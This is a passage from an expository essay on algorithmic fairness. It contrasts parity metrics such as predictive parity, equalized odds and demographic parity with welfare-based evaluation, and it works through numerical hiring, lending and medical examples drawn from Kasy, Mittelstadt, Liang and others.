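Kasy made up both stories to bring out a pattern in how the experts reason. Each expert takes the decision-maker's goal as given, whether profit or good grades, and objects to unequal treatment only where the goal cannot account for it. Kasy calls this the fairness paradigm and places most parity metrics in it. Under the rival welfare paradigm, an evaluator asks what a promotion would do for Lakisha's income and status, or what a university place would do for a student's later career, and gives more weight to people who are worse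 off. The verdicts on both stories can then flip. (They need not. If John comes from a poorer family than the students who took the last places, a welfare calculation might favour John too.)

Kasy (2025) argues in *The Means of Prediction* that people who treat bias as a departure from profit maximisation appear to speak for disadvantaged groups but are in fact asking firms to pursue profit more consistently.

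### Why a perfect predictor always passes

The charge has a short proof behind it. Take an employer who pays a wage c for each hire and gains M, where M = 1 for a productive worker and M = 0 for an unproductive one, and c lies between 0 and 1. The expected profit on a hire is m(X) − c, so the employer hires everyone whose predicted merit m(X) is above c. Now suppose the features reveal merit perfectly, so that m(X) = M. The employer then hires all the productive applicants and nobody else, and

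$$P(M = 1 \mid D = 1, A = 0) = P(M = 1 \mid D = 1, A = 1) = 1,$$

which is predictive parity. Equalized odds holds too, because every productive applicant gets a job and every unproductive one is turned down, whatever their group.

The proof doesn't depend on how many members of each group are productive, or why. If 60% of one group and 5% of the other are productive, perhaps because the second group went to terrible schools, the employer hires 60% of the first and 5% of the second and meets both conditions. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, conclude that predictive parity is of limited use as a criticism. An unconstrained employer can violate it only by failing to maximise profit, measuring merit wrongly, or predicting merit imperfectly.

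Perfect prediction is also one of the exceptions in the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Kasy emphasises this exception, arguing that the metrics conflict in practice because they are different approximations to profit maximisation, and that the conflicts fade as predictions improve.

### Prejudice as wasted profit

Economists had this idea long before computer scientists did. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker described prejudiced employers as giving up profit to avoid hiring members of a group. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. It shows up in the data because these employers reject members of one group who would have been more profitable than some of those hired from the other.

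Knowles, Persico and Todd used the same reasoning in 2001 to look for prejudice in police searches of cars on a highway. They compared hit rates, the share of searched cars in which officers found drugs. They argued that if officers find drugs less often when they search black drivers, they must be searching those drivers on weaker grounds, which wastes searches and suggests prejudice. Their condition for no prejudice is equal hit rates, which is the same as predictive parity.

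But Becker's theory concerns the person an officer is only just willing to search, while a hit rate averages over everyone searched. In an example from Kasy, a search is worth making if the chance of finding drugs is above 50%, and half the drivers in each group show some suspicious sign. Among drivers with the sign, all of Group 1 and three quarters of Group 0 carry drugs. Among drivers without it, nobody in Group 1 and a quarter of Group 0 do. An unprejudiced officer searches exactly the drivers with the sign. The hit rates are then 100% for Group 1 and 75% for Group 0, so the test wrongly points to prejudice against Group 0.

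The theory also allows a great deal of unequal treatment. If group membership helps to predict merit, a profit-maximising employer will use it, which economists call statistical discrimination. If customers spend less when a woman serves them, hiring fewer women raises profit, and Becker's test would not count this against the employer.

### Three cases in which parity improves and welfare falls

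Kasy and Abebe name three limits of the usual parity metrics. The metrics permit any inequality that merit can justify, measure only treatment inside the decision system, and compare groups while ignoring inequality within each group. A small numerical case illustrates each limit. The welfare score below is the mean of the square roots of people's outcomes, which ranks distributions in the same order as Atkinson's function at ε = 0.5.

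Better information about merit can bring about predictive parity while lowering welfare. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, in which 60% of Group 0 and 40% of Group 1 are productive. The wage is 0.3, and a person's outcome is 1 with a job and 0 without. (Kasy and Abebe leave these numbers open, and any wage below both shares will do.) At first the employer can see only which group an applicant belongs to, and it hires everyone because even a 40% chance of productivity is worth a wage of 0.3. This violates predictive parity, because the average merit of the people hired is 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other. Then the employer gets a test that reveals merit perfectly, and it hires only the productive half. Predictive parity now holds, but half the applicants are out of work, so the welfare score falls from 1 to 0.5.

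The score oddly leaves out the employer, whose profit rises from 0.20 to 0.35 per applicant. The change would still lower the score if profit were included, since applicants lose 0.5 on average. Kasy later allows that a mixed measure could give profits some weight.

The second case concerns inequality outside the system. Half of each group is productive, and the employer can tell which half. Members of Group 0 have an outcome of 1 even without a job, perhaps because their families own more, while members of Group 1 have 0. A job adds 1 to anyone's outcome. The state pays the employer a subsidy of 1 for each hire from Group 1, so the employer takes everyone in Group 1 and the productive half of Group 0. When the state abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires on merit alone, and average merit among Group 1's hires rises from 0.5 to 1, the same as Group 0's. But the outcome for unproductive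 members of Group 1 drops from 1 to 0, and no other applicant's outcome changes. The subsidy had been making up for an inequality that existed before anyone applied, but under a metric limited to hiring decisions it can only count as favouritism.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) raises the related worry that we may learn very little from a system's selection and error rates about what happens to the people it judges. For the same reason, the audits that Kasy and Abebe propose track outcomes such as jail time.

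In the third case, a regulator orders the employer to meet predictive parity. Merit now comes in degrees, a hire costs 0.7, and a person's outcome is their merit, plus 1 if they get the job. There are eight applicants.

| Applicants | Merit | Outcome before the order | Outcome after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, one person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 1, one person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group 1, one person | 2 | 3 | 3 |
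| Group 1, one person | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Group 0, two people | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 0, two people | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Before the order, the employer hires everyone with merit of at least 1. The average merit of those hired is 2 in Group 1 and 1.5 in Group 0. Even a perfectly informed profit-maximiser can therefore fail predictive parity when merit comes in degrees; the proof above applies only when merit is yes or no. To comply with the order, the employer stops hiring the two weaker members of Group 0, which raises that group's average to 2. Nobody gains from this, including the employer. The variance of outcomes rises from 1.23 to 1.61 (Kasy and Abebe print 1.24 for the first figure), and the welfare score falls from 1.43 to 1.33.

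The result in this last case depends on the cost of hiring. The employer could also have complied by hiring all eight applicants, because both groups have an average merit of 1.5. At a cost of 0.7 per hire, this is slightly less profitable than dropping the two weaker members of Group 0, but at any cost below two thirds it is more profitable. The order would then have given a job to the worst-off person in the table and raised the welfare score to 1.55. So the example shows that a parity rule can increase inequality inside a group, but whether it does depends on the employer's most profitable way to comply.

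The next table puts the three cases side by side and adds the gap in hiring rates, which is what demographic parity looks at.

| Change | Gap in average merit of those hired | Gap in hiring rates | Variance of outcomes | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction arrives | 0.2 → 0 | 0 → 20 points | 0 → 0.25 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Subsidy ends | 0.5 → 0 | 50 points → 0 | 0.19 → 0.50 | 1.10 → 0.85 |
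| Regulator requires predictive parity | 0.5 → 0 | 25 points → 25 points, reversed | 1.23 → 1.61 | 1.43 → 1.33 |

In all three cases the applicants' total also falls, so welfare would drop even at ε = 0, and someone who doesn't care about equality could still object.

### How much inequality lies inside groups?

Two years before Kasy and Abebe's paper, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, had found a way to measure what group comparisons leave out. They gave each person a benefit score b, equal to 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an unqualified person whom the system selects, and 0 for a qualified person whom it rejects. They then measured how unequal the scores are with an index from the generalized entropy family, which economists use for incomes. The version they used in their experiments is

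$$I = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

where μ is the mean benefit. This index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone had the average score of their group. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The Gini coefficient does not split this way.

In the hiring-style example from the start of this reference, 50 of 100 applicants in Group 0 and 20 of 100 in Group 1 are qualified, and the system selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in each group. The average benefit is 1 in Group 0 and 1.12 in Group 1. Total inequality is 0.087, and the between-group part is only 0.0016, less than 2% of the total.

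A designer who cared only about the between-group part could remove it by rejecting 12 more of the qualified members of Group 1. Both averages would then be exactly 1, but total inequality would rise by about half, to 0.13. Speicher and colleagues prove a general version for models that meet a given accuracy requirement. If the model with the lowest between-group inequality has less of it than the model with the lowest total inequality, it must have more inequality within groups and more in total. This follows because the two parts add up to the total.

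They also used ProPublica's COMPAS records, varying the share of defendants whom a simple model labelled as risky. Total inequality reached about 0.6, but the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded 0.01. They then trained models under a constraint that narrowed the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As the gap shrank, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also rose over part of the range.

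The 0.01 does not show that group differences hardly matter. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 vary a lot between individuals when predictions are poor, and the models were right only about two times in three, so group averages differ little by comparison. Few people would call the racial gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found in the same records negligible. Dividing the population more finely, for example by race, gender and age together, also automatically increases the between-group share. The benefit score, like the one in Heidari and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, is based on merit and leaves out welfare.

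Later tests support the pattern but make the trade-off look milder. Dentcheva and Tian's *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) applied the same split to census data on incomes and on public health insurance. Every method that constrained gaps between groups increased within-group inequality in every setting, though always by less than 0.4% on the insurance data. On the same data, their own method, which penalises a model when some groups have higher losses than others but doesn't force the gaps to close, reduced within-group inequality by about a tenth while narrowing the gaps between groups. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025), a study of recommender systems, again finds more unfairness within groups than between them, however it divides the users.

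### Where the critique overreaches

Demographic parity is the obvious exception to the claim that parity metrics express the decision-maker's interests, since its formula does not mention merit. Kasy acknowledges this, and his 2026 lecture slides, *Fairness and machine learning*, list it among the measures that share only some of the limits. The table of three cases shows which limits. When prediction becomes perfect, the hiring rates go from equal to 20 points apart, so demographic parity reflects the harm. When the subsidy ends, the rates become equal, so the change satisfies demographic parity even though it takes jobs from the worst-off group and gives nothing to other applicants. Kasy adds that equal treatment cannot close an existing gap. If Group 1 starts one unit behind and a job is worth one unit, the groups end up level only if everyone in Group 1 gets a job and nobody in Group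 0 does.

Even the metrics that take merit into account can be justified by the interests of the people subject to the decisions. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) reinterprets these metrics as comparisons of how much those people benefit, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contains a proof for predictive parity. Suppose that in either group, a borrower who repays gains 5 from the loan and one who defaults loses 2. If a share q of a group's borrowers repay, their average gain is 5q − 2(1 − q), or 7q − 2. The average gain is therefore equal in two groups exactly when q is the same in both, which is predictive parity. This calculation includes only the borrowers' gains and losses, not the bank's profit.

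This seems to me a good answer to the claim that predictive parity can only express a lender's interests, but a weaker defence of the metric itself. The equivalence holds only if the gains are the same in both groups, and it compares only people who got loans, which leaves out the applicants the bank refused.

Kasy's proof also describes a limit that real systems do not reach, and the approach to the limit can be slow for small groups. Kasy does give a bound for imperfect prediction. If R is the profit per applicant that the employer loses through mistakes, then for productive applicants

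$$\left| P(D{=}1 \mid M{=}1, A{=}1) - P(D{=}1 \mid M{=}1, A{=}0) \right| \le \frac{R}{\min(c, 1-c)} \left( \frac{1}{P(A{=}1, M{=}1)} + \frac{1}{P(A{=}0, M{=}1)} \right).$$

A small loss of profit guarantees a small gap between groups only when neither group is small. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in Group 1, with half of each group productive and a wage of 0.5. If the employer's only mistake is to reject 20 of the 50 productive members of Group 1, profit is still 96% of the maximum. Yet 40% of the productive people in Group 1 are rejected, compared with none in Group 0, and the bound would have allowed a gap of 44 points. An accountant might never notice this, but anyone who checked equalized odds would. A firm can therefore earn close to the maximum profit while seriously harming a minority, which weakens Kasy's suggestion that bias is unlikely to be a central cause of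 racial inequality where firms predict well.

Bad labels raise a similar issue. The economist Ludwig and co-authors note that firms train résumé-screening software on past hiring decisions, which may have been discriminatory. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group are productive, but past managers marked 10 of the productive ones in Group 1 as unproductive. Software that perfectly reproduces the managers' records selects 50 people from Group 0 and 40 from Group 1.

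The software satisfies predictive parity and equalized odds when judged against those records. An auditor with an accurate measure of productivity would find that it still satisfies predictive parity, because everyone selected is productive. The auditor would also find that it violates equalized odds, because it rejects a fifth of Group 1's productive members. The gap in selection rates would have been visible without any data on merit, but an auditor could not tell from the gap alone whether the records were wrong or the groups differed. The employer and Group 1 share an interest here, because the employer is losing ten good workers. A metric that expresses the employer's goal can therefore protect people whom the employer is harming by accident or out of prejudice.

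Kasy calls such bias insidious in *The Means of Prediction*, but the fairness and welfare paradigms give different reasons why it matters. In the fairness paradigm, only inequality that comes from bias is illegitimate. In the welfare paradigm, bias is one of the mechanisms that make people's lives unequal, so a parity test can help find the cause of a harm and a place to intervene. Accurate predictions can also do harm. If women and minorities find it harder to move to another town for work, pricing software may learn that they will accept lower wages and offer them less.

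## Can enforcing parity leave the protected group worse off?

In Kasy and Abebe's hiring example, two people lost their jobs and nobody gained one because of an order to equalise the average merit of hires. A parity constraint can also hurt the group it is meant to protect, as the example of a lender with very little information shows.

Suppose the lender knows only whether an applicant owns a home. Each group has 100 applicants. Group 0 has 60 homeowners and Group 1 has 30. In both groups, 90% of owners and 50% of non-owners would repay. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 6, so a loan to an owner earns 0.3 on average and a loan to a non-owner loses 2.5. Without a parity requirement, the lender approves only the owners.

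Now suppose a regulator caps the gap between the two approval rates, and the law forbids the lender to use group membership. The lender can narrow the gap by rejecting owners, which costs it 0.3 each time, or by lending to non-owners, which costs it 2.5 each time. Rejecting owners costs less, so the lender does that, choosing whom to reject by lottery.

| Largest gap allowed | Approved in Group 0 | Approved in Group 1 | Lender's profit |
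|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 60 | 30 | 27 |
| 20 points | 40 | 20 | 18 |
| 10 points | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every step towards demographic parity reduces the number of loans to both groups, and at exact parity nobody gets one. A lender that could use group membership would do less damage. It would approve all 30 owners in Group 1 and only 30 of the 60 in Group 0, so Group 1 would neither gain nor lose.

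### Why equalising a rate tends to lower one

A parity metric requires two rates to be equal but doesn't specify what the rate should be. Demographic parity holds if everyone gets a loan, if nobody does, or if both groups get loans at the same rate in between. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains that developers usually settle the level by choosing the most accurate model that meets the constraint. Accuracy falls least when the changes affect people whose predictions are uncertain, so the most accurate way to reach parity is to approve some uncertain cases in the group with the lower rate and reject some in the group with the higher rate. Raising the lower rate to match the higher one would mean overruling predictions in which the model has more confidence.

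They illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white ones. To add some invented numbers, suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system catches 60 of the black patients and 80 of the white ones. The designers flag more of the doubtful cases among black patients, which raises the number caught to 70 but leads to some unnecessary scans. The designers judge that flagging even more would cause too many false alarms. A designer who insists on equal opportunity can still close the remaining gap by marking some white patients as low risk until the system catches only 70 of them too. The system then misses ten more white patients with cancer, and no black patient is better off.

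If scans were scarce, the second step might free some for black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" only for cases where one group's loss does not benefit the other.

They also ran the standard tutorial code of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They enforced three parity metrics separately, and each time the rate rose for one sex and fell for the other. Women's rate fell on one metric, the share of low earners correctly labeled as low earners, because it had started higher than men's. Whether that harms women depends on how the prediction is used. If a lender relied on it, more women would get loans by mistake. Reports on fairness methods usually give only the gap between the groups, so they would not show which group's rate rose or fell.

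In all these runs, the group with the lower rate gained. But Mittelstadt and colleagues report that most of the methods Zietlow and co-authors tested in computer vision narrowed the gap in recall, the share of true cases a system finds, by lowering average recall for every group. None of the methods had used fresh data to check its error rates, so the models probably just got worse.

### The levelling-down objection

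Derek Parfit named this the levelling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when the better off lose what they have and nobody else gains. Parfit's starkest case is blinding everyone who can see so that they are no better off than the blind. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this would be good in one way, and must say the same about abolishing public housing to end unequal access to it. To many people it seems plain that neither change would be good in any way, since neither would make anyone better off.

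Most philosophers who value equality can answer the levelling-down objection because they also value welfare. A pluralist egalitarian can say that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect, equality, but far worse overall. A model trained to close a gap between groups is optimized only for parity and accuracy, not for welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default", since developers end up, without choosing it, with a position that few philosophers defend.

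### Stricter constraints and fewer loans

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, looked at what happens as a developer gradually tightens a parity constraint. Real constraints usually allow some slack. If g is whatever the metric compares, such as a selection rate, the constraint is

$$\left| E[g \mid A = 1] - E[g \mid A = 0] \right| \le \tau,$$

where τ is the tolerance. (Hu and Chen write ε for it.) At τ = 0 the groups must be exactly equal, and at a large τ the constraint has no effect.

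Their classifier is a support vector machine, which gives each person a score θ·x + b, a weighted sum of features plus a constant, and makes a positive decision if the score is above zero. Training looks for weights that put people on the correct side of zero with some room to spare. Decisions jump from 0 to 1, which makes constraints on them hard to optimise, so Hu and Chen use a stand-in that earlier researchers devised. It limits the covariance between group membership and the score:

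$$\left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (A_i - \bar{A})(\theta \cdot x_i + b) \right| \le \tau.$$

Each group's welfare is the share of its members who get a positive decision, on the assumption that everyone wants one.

When the developer tightens τ slightly, the weights shift and the classifier fits the data less well, but if the change is small enough, nobody's score crosses zero. The system then looks fairer by its own measure and performs worse for the developer, while every applicant gets the same decision as before. At certain values of τ, the score of someone near the boundary does cross zero. That person may gain or lose a positive decision, because neither the training objective nor the constraint counts how many people in a group get what they want. A series of losses can leave both groups with fewer positive decisions. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the smaller τ violates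 the Pareto principle, the principle that we should prefer an option everyone prefers.

On the Adult data, the constraint had no effect when τ was about 0.175 or higher. As τ fell below that, the welfare of women and of men fluctuated. Hu and Chen point to stricter settings where a looser one would have left at least one of the three parties (women, men and the developer) better off and none worse off.

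The sizes of the changes in these curves are doubtful because the tally behind them counts people as misclassified once they reach the maximum penalty weight in training. A support vector machine can also give that weight to someone it classifies correctly but who is too close to the decision boundary. Still, the home-ownership lender example shows with simple arithmetic that enforcing parity can leave the protected group worse off. Whether it does also depends on the assumption that people want positive decisions, since defendants might welcome fewer of them from a system like COMPAS.

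### The fairness-accuracy frontier

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026) shows in general when a smaller gap requires harm to both groups. Each algorithm has an error rate for each group. One algorithm dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two errors is no wider, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the algorithms that no other dominates.

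The effect of enforcing parity depends on what information the designer has. Suppose a test gives the right answer for three quarters of Group 0 and two thirds of Group 1, and the designer sees the test result but not the group. Following the test gives both groups their lowest error, 25% and 33%. The only way to shrink the gap is to ignore the test some of the time. Replacing it with a coin toss in half of all cases raises the errors to 37.5% and 41.7%, and they become equal only at 50%, when the designer ignores the test completely. Liang and colleagues call such inputs group-skewed, meaning that the same group has the lower error whichever group the designer tries to serve.

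Other inputs are group-balanced, which means that each group has lower error than the other under the algorithm designed for that group. Frequent changes of address might be a good sign for rich borrowers, who move for new jobs, and a bad sign for poor ones, who move because of evictions. Changing how the algorithm uses this feature lowers one group's error and raises the other's. With balanced inputs, a proposal that raises both groups' errors is always a mistake, however much one cares about the gap between them.

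If the algorithm can use group membership, then everywhere on the frontier the worse-served group has the lowest error the data allow, and the designer narrows the gap by raising the other group's error. Banning the use of race or sex can therefore leave the worse-served group with higher error than it would otherwise have.

Liang and colleagues estimated frontiers for two medical datasets. In the first, which has records of 48,784 patients, the task is to predict who will have more than six chronic illnesses in the following year. The algorithm that is best for black patients misclassifies 4.2% of black patients and 1.9% of white patients, while the one that is best for white patients misclassifies 4.9% of black patients and 1.8% of white patients. White patients have the lower error under both algorithms, so the inputs are skewed, and narrowing the gap mostly means raising both error rates.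 In the second, which has 101,766 hospital records of people with diabetes, the task is to predict who will return to hospital. The error is about 39% for both women and men, and there is almost no trade-off between the two groups.

The low error rates in the first dataset make the algorithm look better than it is. So few patients become that ill that predicting nobody will is wrong for only 6% of black patients and 2% of white patients. These error rates also count a missed illness as no worse than an unnecessary check.

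Liang and colleagues say that raising both groups' errors can be justified when inputs are skewed, but only in the weak sense that some evaluator in the broad class they consider would choose it. That class includes people who care only about the gap between the groups' errors. An evaluator who minimises total errors, or the errors of the worse-served group, would refuse.

### What newer work adds

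These frontiers assume that the designer knows how features relate to outcomes in the whole population, but a lender has a limited number of records, often fewer for one group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) shows for linear models that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the total effect on error is small. A designer who aims at one balance between the groups may therefore get another without noticing. To counter this, the paper recommends that when the groups are similar, the designer sample more from the group that has more weight in the objective and whose features vary more. When the groups are very different and the designer must also learn how features are distributed in each, the samples should be closer to equal in size.

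The missing outcomes of rejected applicants are another obstacle. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, address it for rules judged on accuracy and demographic parity. If the data show that an existing rule cannot be on the frontier, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Empirical applications are still to come. A regulator who could show that such a replacement exists would have good reason to ask why the bank was not using it.

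Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that when the decision-maker can use any rule, the best trade-offs between fairness and performance give each group its own cut-off on the predicted probability of success. On the Adult data, a logistic regression trained on 5,000 people and tested on 40,222 followed this pattern. With the gap in selection rates held to 5 points, the cut-off fell for one sex and rose for the other. A competing method that had no access to sex produced roughly the same two cut-offs.

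Under some parity metrics the cut-off reverses, and the system selects the people with the lowest probability instead of the highest. Wilms and Heitz construct an artificial population in which a treatment helps a sick patient by 1 and harms a healthy one by 1. The hospital gains 1 from each correct treatment and loses 0.5 from each mistaken one, so with no constraint it treats anyone whose chance of being sick is above a third. When it must also narrow the gap in average benefit between two groups, it raises the cut-off for Group 0 to 42%, which spares some people a treatment that would probably hurt them. For Group 1, which benefits more on average, it lowers the cut-off until it treats everyone, including healthy people. This leaves a gap of about 0.18. To narrow it further, the hospital starts withholding treatment from the members of Group 1 who are most likely to be sick.

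A developer who trained a model to maximise the hospital's score under that constraint, and checked only the gap, could end up with something close to this policy, even though no hospital would announce it.

### Loans that lower credit scores

Parity can harm people by granting favourable decisions as well as by withholding them, as Lydia Liu and co-authors argued in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). They modelled how a loan affects the borrower's credit score. The score rises if the borrower repays and falls after a default, so a loan that is very likely to fail leaves the borrower worse off on average than a refusal.

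Go back to the home-ownership lender, and suppose the regulator won't accept fewer loans to Group 0. The lender must approve 60 people in Group 1 as well, and 30 of them will be non-owners, half of whom will default. Let repayment add 75 points to a score and default take off 150. With a repayment probability of p, the average change is

$$75p - 150(1 - p) = 225p - 150,$$

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. An owner gains 52.5 points on average and a non-owner loses 37.5.

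| Approved in Group 1 | Average change in score, whole group |
|---|---|
| 30 (owners only) | +15.8 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 80 | −3.0 |

At 60 approvals the group still gains from lending, but less than it would have without the constraint, which Liu and co-authors call relative harm. At 80 approvals its average score falls, which they call active harm.

If non-owners repaid 75% of the time, parity would help Group 1 instead of hurting it. An unconstrained lender would still turn them down, because it needs an 86% repayment rate to break even, but each loan would raise the borrower's score by 19 points on average. People whose repayment rates fall between the borrower's break-even point and the lender's would benefit from loans that an unconstrained lender refuses. Whether a parity constraint helps depends on how many of the extra loans go to these people.

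A credit score is only part of a borrower's welfare. Someone who defaults on a car loan after a year of driving to a new job may still be glad to have had the car, while someone who loses a home over the debt suffers more than a 150-point drop in their score. The model also covers only one round of lending.

### What a defender of parity can reply

These examples all measure harm against accurate records, but records are often biased. The résumé software described earlier reproduced past managers' records and so passed over ten productive members of Group 1. Demographic parity would force it to select ten more people from that group. If the software ranks the ten wronged applicants highest among those it rejected, the constraint removes every error. Tested against the managers' records, though, those ten correct selections would look like mistakes, so an apparent loss of accuracy can actually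 be an improvement.

Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl worked out conditions for this in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019). In their model, the data mislabel or leave out qualified members of one group, and training under equal opportunity can recover the classifier that is best for the true labels. They assume the groups' true base rates are equal. The reply also requires a model that still ranks people well. If the résumé software could not distinguish the productive people among the 60 rejected members of Group 1 and picked ten at random, fewer than two of the ten would be productive on average, and total errors would rise from 10 to about 17.

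Others would treat the trade-off as a reason to get better information. If the home-ownership lender could tell from payment records exactly who would repay, it would lend to 74 people in Group 0 and 62 in Group 1. The gap would fall from 30 points to 12, and more people in both groups would have a loan. Liang and colleagues' theory supports this, since a new input that turns skewed data into balanced data removes any reason to raise both groups' errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend using parity metrics to diagnose problems and replacing the demand for equal rates with a minimum rate for every group. In the cancer example, a minimum of 70 cases caught per 100 would have required the first step but not the second. Somebody still has to decide how high to set the minimum and how many false alarms to accept to reach it.

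Some people value equality for its own sake. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects sometimes chose a more equal split of money that left everyone with less, although other studies find that only a minority have such preferences. Giving up a benefit can also be a tactic. When opponents sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county suspended marriage licences for everybody until the courts had ruled on the state's law. Supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed this because it was temporary and put pressure on the state. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly hold back a model that works well only for the majority, which would give the company a commercial reason to fix it. This defence requires somebody to choose the sacrifice openly and for a purpose, which doesn't happen when a training algorithm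 marks cancer patients as low risk.

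## How would a welfare-maximising system treat different groups?

A welfare-maximising system selects the people whose selection adds most to the welfare score. It sets no target for each group's selection rate, so the rates follow from those choices. Chen, Hooker and Leben worked out when these rates match those a parity metric requires.

### Ranking people by what selection adds

In their model, each person has a baseline, which is the outcome Y⁰ without selection, and a gain from selection, Y¹ − Y⁰. The decision-maker can select a fixed number of people and scores the result with Atkinson's function. That function is a sum over people, so selecting somebody changes only their own term, and the change is

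$$\Delta = \frac{(Y^1)^{1-\varepsilon} - (Y^0)^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

or ln Y¹ − ln Y⁰ when ε = 1. The best rule is to rank everyone by Δ and go down the list until the places run out. Group membership appears nowhere in the formula, so the groups get different selection rates only because their members differ in baseline or gain.

A large gain raises Δ, and so does a low baseline if ε is above zero. These can favour different people, because those with the lowest baselines sometimes gain least. For example, a training course does little for someone who cannot pay for childcare while attending it. Whose Δ is larger then depends on ε.

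Chen and colleagues work through three scenarios, each at three overall selection rates. In an invented example of such a model, a city has 100 places on a training course and 200 applicants, 100 in each group. Without the course, members of Group 0 earn 40 and members of Group 1 earn 20, in thousands of dollars a year. The course would raise earnings in Group 0 by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 12. The table shows the share of Group 1 that gets a place under three assumptions about that group's gains. Equal selection rates would give places to 50% of each group.

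| ε | Group 1 gains 0 to 12 | Group 1 gains 0 to 8 | Group 1 gains −4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 48% | 39% |
| 1 | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| 2 | 82% | 75% | 54% |
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 65% |

At ε = 0, the group with larger gains gets more places. At ε = 1, where percentage gains count, the city in the middle column selects everyone whose earnings would rise by more than about 17%. That threshold is $3,400 for a member of Group 1 and $6,900 for a member of Group 0. Group 1 therefore gets 57 places and Group 0 gets 43.

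In the last column, the course would make a third of Group 1 worse off, perhaps because they would leave steady work for a qualification that employers ignore. Chen and colleagues include a similar scenario, where the protected group's selection rate rises with ε and then levels off at two thirds. Concern for the badly off, however strong, is no reason to select people who would become poorer as a result.

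### Where parity appears

Demographic parity does appear in the example, but at values of ε that depend on the gains and on how many places there are.

| Places for 200 applicants | Group 1 gains 0 to 12 | Group 1 gains 0 to 8 | Group 1 gains −4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ε = 0 | ε ≈ 0.6 | ε ≈ 0.8 |
| 100 | ε = 0 | ε ≈ 0.6 | ε ≈ 1.5 |
| 160 | ε = 0 | ε ≈ 0.6 | never |

When the two groups gain equally, an evaluator indifferent to inequality (ε = 0) would choose equal rates, and anyone with ε above zero would favour the poorer group. When Group 1 gains less, its lower baseline offsets its smaller gains at about ε = 0.6. In the last column, equal rates are best at ε = 0.8 when the city has 40 places and at ε = 1.5 when it has 100, so no single ε justifies equal rates at both capacities. With 160 places, equal rates would select 80 people from each group, and selection would leave 13 of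 the 80 from Group 1 worse off.

Equalized odds does better if "qualified" means those who would gain from the course. In the last column, that is everyone in Group 0 and 67 people in Group 1. At about ε = 0.6, the city selects 60 people from Group 0 and 40 from Group 1, so 60% of qualified people in each group get a place, and nobody whom the course would harm gets one. This happens near ε = 0.6 whether the city has 40, 100 or 160 places. An evaluator with that degree of inequality aversion therefore has a reason to accept equalized odds here, but one with ε = 0 or ε = 2 does not. The result also depends on the definition of "qualified". A lender defines qualified people as those who repay, and someone can repay a loan that did them little good.

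Predictive parity holds in this example at every ε, because everyone selected in either group is qualified. It therefore cannot help in choosing between 33 and 65 places for Group 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that predictive parity has limited usefulness. They find that the welfare function can justify demographic parity or equalized odds under certain conditions, but that it often requires departing from both.

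*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (February 2026) connects equal opportunity with a max-min rule, which picks the allocation that is best for the worst-off group, judged by how many of its members who need the resource get it. The two rules coincide under certain conditions, including that every group could still use extra places. They can differ when base rates do, because equal opportunity gives more places to the group with the higher rate. Suppose 40 of 100 people in one group need help and 20 of 100 in the other, and there are 30 places. Equal opportunity gives 20 places to the first group and 10 to the second, so half of those in need get help in each. Max-min gives 15 to each, so a person in need has a 38% chance of help in the first group and a 75% chance in the second, which is hard to defend to the people in the first group. The welfare rule of Chen and colleagues avoids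 this by ranking individuals.

### Equity in the cut-off and accuracy in the prediction

So far the city has known everyone's baseline and gain, but a real system has to predict them. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) prove that a planner who makes the decisions and cares only about social welfare should not adjust the prediction model for the sake of equity, either by hiding race from it or by adding a parity constraint to its training. They call this result equity irrelevance.

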